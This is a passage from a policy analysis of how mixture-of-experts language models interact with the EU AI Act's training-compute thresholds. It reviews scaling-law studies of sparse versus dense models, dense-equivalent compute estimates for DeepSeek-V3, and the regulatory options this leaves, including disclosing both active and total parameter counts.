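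If the Commission finds that a provider failed to notify it of a model that had passed the threshold, the Commission can itself designate the model and fine the provider. The extra duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so reporting a low figure delays them only until someone checks it.

### How many models are close enough for this to matter

An obvious reply is that errors of a few percent matter only near a threshold. That is correct, and for most sparse models with published figures it disposes of the problem:

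| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP with active parameters | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Beam | 22.65 | 23.8 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 | 45 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |

Only V4-Pro is within 30% of the threshold. The other four would need two to four times as much compute to reach it, which is more than counting attention, prediction modules and optimizers together could add. If compute were calculated from total parameters, all four DeepSeek models would be above 10^25. Choosing the right parameter count therefore matters for nearly every sparse model, but few are close enough to the threshold for the smaller omissions to matter.

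Five models from two developers are a small sample, and companies with closed models rarely publish token counts. The number of models affected can also be roughly estimated from the tolerance, which lets a developer report a figure below the threshold only if the true value is between 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25. If the models above the threshold were spread evenly between 10^25 and 10^26 on a logarithmic scale, about 11% of them would fall in that band. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold. If there were fifty, five or six would be in the band, and some of those would be dense.

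The estimate would be too low if developers planned their training runs to finish just under the threshold. Published figures are too few to show whether this happens. A cluster of reported figures between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 would be a reason to investigate, because any run that crossed the threshold but was reported below it, within the tolerance, would fall in that range.

More models fall near the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Of the eight small models in the Commission's guidelines, three are within 30% of it, at 7.5 × 10^22, 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^23. A sparse model with 3 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 5.6 trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards. For developers of small sparse models, leaving attention or a prediction module out of the count could therefore decide whether the Act's basic duties apply, though these mostly concern documentation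 and copyright.

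## What the idle parameters add to capability

An accurate count puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at about a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But the 634 billion parameters that a given token skips are still trained on other tokens, and they probably make V3 better than a dense model trained with the same number of operations. Researchers have studied the size of this advantage mostly in small models, by training dense and sparse models on equal compute and comparing their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token.

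### Adding idle parameters at fixed compute

Abnar and colleagues trained models with compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations, leaving between 0 and 98% of the experts idle. At every budget, loss fell as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could be trained on more tokens with the same compute.

The gain appears to come from the idle parameters rather than from dividing the feed-forward block into small pieces. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Slicing and Dicing*, as part of more than 2,000 training runs. When they split the block into pieces and kept all of them active, the models got worse. When they added idle experts, or made the experts larger while using fewer of them per token, the models generally improved. The gains continued up to the sparsest setting, where a layer held 128 times as many expert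 parameters as each token used.

These were small models, with at most 300 million active parameters and about 20 training tokens per active parameter. The largest runs therefore took about 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a study from Amazon, found the same pattern in models with up to 79 billion total parameters. At a fixed number of operations, the fitted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the sparsest considered, which left about 98% of their parameters idle.

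The best sparsity was lower when the hardware and training time were fixed instead. With four servers for five days, the chips couldn't complete the planned number of operations once more than 96% of the parameters were idle, because very sparse models use chips less efficiently. This inefficiency increases the chip time needed but doesn't make the finished model less capable for a given number of training operations.

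### A formula for dense and sparse models

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained 270 models with up to 5 billion total parameters and fitted one formula to all of them. For a given number of experts, it reduces to

loss = m × N^(−μ) + n × D^(−ν) + c

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the data grows, while c is the part of the loss that neither can remove. The other four coefficients, m, μ, n and ν, depend on the number of experts. For a dense model, m is 30.36, μ is 0.1817, n is 53.98 and ν is 0.1965. For a model with eight experts, one of which processes each token, m is 21.83, μ is 0.1676, n is 119.9 and ν is 0.2338.

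The table applies the formula to the best dense model and the best eight-expert model for a budget of 10^20 operations.

| | Dense | Eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1.7 billion | 0.99 billion |
| Training tokens | 9.7 billion | 17 billion |
| Model-size term | 0.639 | 0.678 |
| Data term | 0.589 | 0.486 |
| Constant c | 1.364 | 1.364 |
| Predicted loss | 2.59 | 2.53 |

Having fewer active parameters hurts the sparse model a little, but the extra data more than makes up for it. According to the formula, a dense model would need about 1.7 × 10^20 operations to reach the same loss, which is 1.7 times the compute used by the MoE run. With 32 experts, the multiple rises to 2.9.

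The total-parameter count greatly overstates this advantage. By the paper's sizing rules, the eight-expert model has about 5 billion total parameters. Using that count as N in the 6ND formula gives 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, three times the dense equivalent. Total parameters are therefore the wrong N even for measuring capability instead of arithmetic.

### How much dense compute a run is worth

The newest direct measurement appears to date from July 2025. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models and calculated "efficiency leverage", the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach the same loss. They then tested their predictions by training two larger models on a trillion tokens each, an MoE model with 0.855 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The MoE model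 reached slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about a seventh of the training compute (5.1 × 10^21 operations against 3.7 × 10^22).

That ratio depends on giving both models the same data. A trillion tokens is a lot for a 6.1-billion-parameter dense model, and a larger dense model trained on fewer tokens might have reached the same loss with less compute. Matching the MoE run with a dense model would then take less than seven times the MoE run's compute.

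Later papers don't settle the question. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) predicts lower loss for eight-expert models than for dense ones at 5 × 10^20 and 10^21 operations, but without converting the difference into dense compute. *The qs Inequality* (2026) does make a conversion, using older results. In one of its examples, an MoE model reached a loss of 2.12, while a dense model with the same 1.3 billion active parameters reached 2.34. The paper calculates that a dense model would need 3.7 times as many parameters to catch up:

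(2.34 ÷ 2.12)^(1/0.076) ≈ 3.7

The exponent is about 13, so a 1% error in the measured loss ratio changes the estimate of dense-equivalent compute by about 14%.

The published formulas can give quite different estimates for DeepSeek-V3. V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts, so the joint-law calculation treats it as a model that uses 1 of 32.

| Basis of the conversion | Dense-equivalent compute for V3 | Multiple of its actual compute |
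|---|---|---|
| Joint law, best balance of dense model size and data | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.25 |
| Joint law, dense model trained on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens | 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.4 |
| Formula from Tian and colleagues | 3.9 × 10^25 | 12 |

The first two rows differ only in the dense model chosen for comparison. V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter, far more than the joint law recommends for the lowest loss on that budget, so a dense model with a better balance nearly catches up. (The third row takes the formula's logarithms as base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduces the paper's own example.)

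None of these figures is reliable, because they extrapolate from much smaller runs. The largest run behind the joint law took about 5 × 10^20 operations, and V3 took more than 6,000 times as many. Tian and colleagues fitted their formula to even smaller runs, although their test pair was larger. The studies also disagree about the trend. Tian's and Ludziejewski's teams both found that the advantage of MoE models grows with the budget, whereas Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity helped about equally at all their budgets. Extrapolating by several orders of magnitude widens this disagreement.

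### Equal parameters, compute and data

In most of these comparisons, the sparse model has far more parameters than the dense one. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, compared models with the same total number of parameters. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion, varying the share of parameters that were active.

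The best 2-billion-parameter MoE model used 20% of its parameters per token. It beat a dense model trained with the same 9.1 × 10^20 operations and came close to one trained with 1.8 times as many. However, because each token took less compute, the MoE model needed 4.6 times as much data to use the same total. In a stricter test, the researchers trained MoE models on repeated passes over the dense model's data instead of adding more. The best ones still had lower error on held-out text than dense models with equal compute.

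The benchmark results are less favourable to repetition. A 7-billion-parameter MoE model scored 32.9% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, against 31.3% for a dense model trained with almost twice the compute. With repeated data, the MoE model scored 24.6%, about the same as guessing. Some of the advantage of sparse models therefore depends on having enough fresh text, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

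### Where the gain shrinks

Very high sparsity hurts when total size is fixed. In the 2-billion-parameter experiments, MoE models beat dense ones with the same compute only when roughly 15% to 48% of their parameters were active. Abnar and colleagues found a best level of sparsity for each total size, and it was usually zero for models with up to about 500 million parameters. The two groups disagree on whether the best level changes with model size. Li, Xuyang and colleagues found that having 20% of parameters active was best at every size they tried, and they suspect that Abnar and colleagues' larger models had too little training.

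This doesn't mean that V3, with 5.5% of its parameters active, is too sparse. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much compute per token, so V3's training compute would cover less than a trillion tokens. None of the studies found a level at which more sparsity raised the loss for the same number of operations, as long as developers could add parameters freely. V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro leave 94% and 97% of their parameters idle. Both figures are within the range that Sarkar and colleagues tested, although those tests were at much smaller scale.

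The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. As the number of experts increased, the models kept improving at trivia questions, but at school mathematics problems they improved at first and then got worse. Models with more active parameters could also do better at mathematics than models with the same training loss but fewer active parameters. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute when answering removed the pattern.

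The limit may come from having too little data for so many parameters. In these experiments, mathematical performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. V3 had 22 and V4-Pro 21, so if the result holds at their size, both are near the peak but not past it. Nakamura and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate or the starting weights produced similar gaps between training loss and mathematical ability, so sparsity isn't the only possible cause.

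Abnar and colleagues saw a related effect in reading comprehension, where denser models did better than sparse ones with the same training loss. Idle parameters clearly matter for factual recall, though. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares 41 open MoE models and finds that total parameters account for about 67% of the variation in recall, against 41% for active parameters. An MoE model recalls facts roughly as well as a dense model of the same total size. A single dense-equivalent figure would therefore be too low for some abilities and too high for others.

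Small training budgets are the clearest limit on the MoE advantage, but the least important one for regulation. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found no advantage for MoE models with 10 or 20 million active parameters, but a consistent one from 50 million upwards. When they trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much data and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, the results came close to those of the 50-million models, which suggests that the budget mattered more than the size. The 50-million models took about 3 × 10^17 operations to train, and even the EU's lower threshold is more than 300,000 times higher.

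### What regulators could do about it

The simplest response is to keep counting operations and treat sparsity as one more gain in efficiency. Better data, better optimizers and distillation also let developers get more from each operation, and nobody proposes a correction factor for each of them. MoE designs are now standard among leading models, so a correction would apply to most of the models near the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have much the same effect as a correction and would be easier to check. The drawback of counting only operations is that a sparse model could stay under the 10^25 threshold while matching a dense model above it. If a sparse run matches a dense run that uses two to seven times as much compute, that dense model could have been trained with as many as 2 to 7 × 10^25 operations.

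Converting each run to dense-equivalent compute would address that unfairness, because two equally capable models would get the same number however they were built. But V3's dense equivalent falls above or below the threshold depending on which conversion is used, and that choice is partly a matter of convention. A regulator would have to specify the dense design, its data and the test of equal performance, and update all three as methods improved. A developer near the threshold could dispute every step. Conversion is useful for research and for choosing a threshold, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular company has legal duties.

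A large parameter total is a good reason for a regulator to ask questions about a model, but it would make a bad automatic trigger. Total size is easy to check when the weights are public, and it tracks factual recall, which matters to regulators worried about dangerous knowledge. A separate trigger on total parameters would also catch heavily sparse models that compute thresholds miss. But parameters cost little to store and may have had little training. A trigger at one trillion parameters would have caught the largest model that Artetxe and colleagues trained in 2021, which took about 450 times less compute than the systemic-risk threshold. Lookup tables, such as the 196 billion parameters in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, would also need their own rule.

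Requiring developers to disclose both total and active parameter counts would create little extra work, since they need both to design the model. Together with the number of training tokens, the two counts would let an official check the compute figure and see how much of the model is idle. They would also give researchers data to test the scaling laws on large models, where there is the least evidence. Some developers would object that the active count reveals part of a closed model's design, but the disclosure could be confidential. The main weakness is that disclosure triggers no duties, so it can only supplement a threshold. Combined with an operation count, it still seems the best of the four options, because it adds the missing information without making a developer's legal status depend on a disputed conversion.

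### Compute as a first filter

Critics doubt that any operation count can identify risky models. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds are likely to miss the models that matter. Sparse models support her argument because two developers can use the same compute and end up with models of different ability, and the difference may not be the same for knowledge as for reasoning.

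In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. They would not use compute alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. A first filter can be inexact as long as it is easy to apply and available early, as an operation count is. On this view, an error of a factor of two or three is tolerable because evaluation comes afterwards.

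That answers the critics fairly well for models above the threshold, but less well for those below it. If sparsity makes a model more capable than its compute suggests, the filter can wrongly let it through, and nobody may then carry out the evaluation that would correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore works best if the threshold is low enough to leave a margin for efficient designs and there is some other way to examine models that fall below it.

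EU policymakers took up this problem after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, and they discussed whether 10^25 was still the right threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since a capable model now needs fewer operations. However, the regulator has limited capacity, which favors raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended. Models like V3 would then be at one-thirtieth of the threshold, and the Commission would have to identify them using its power to designate models individually.
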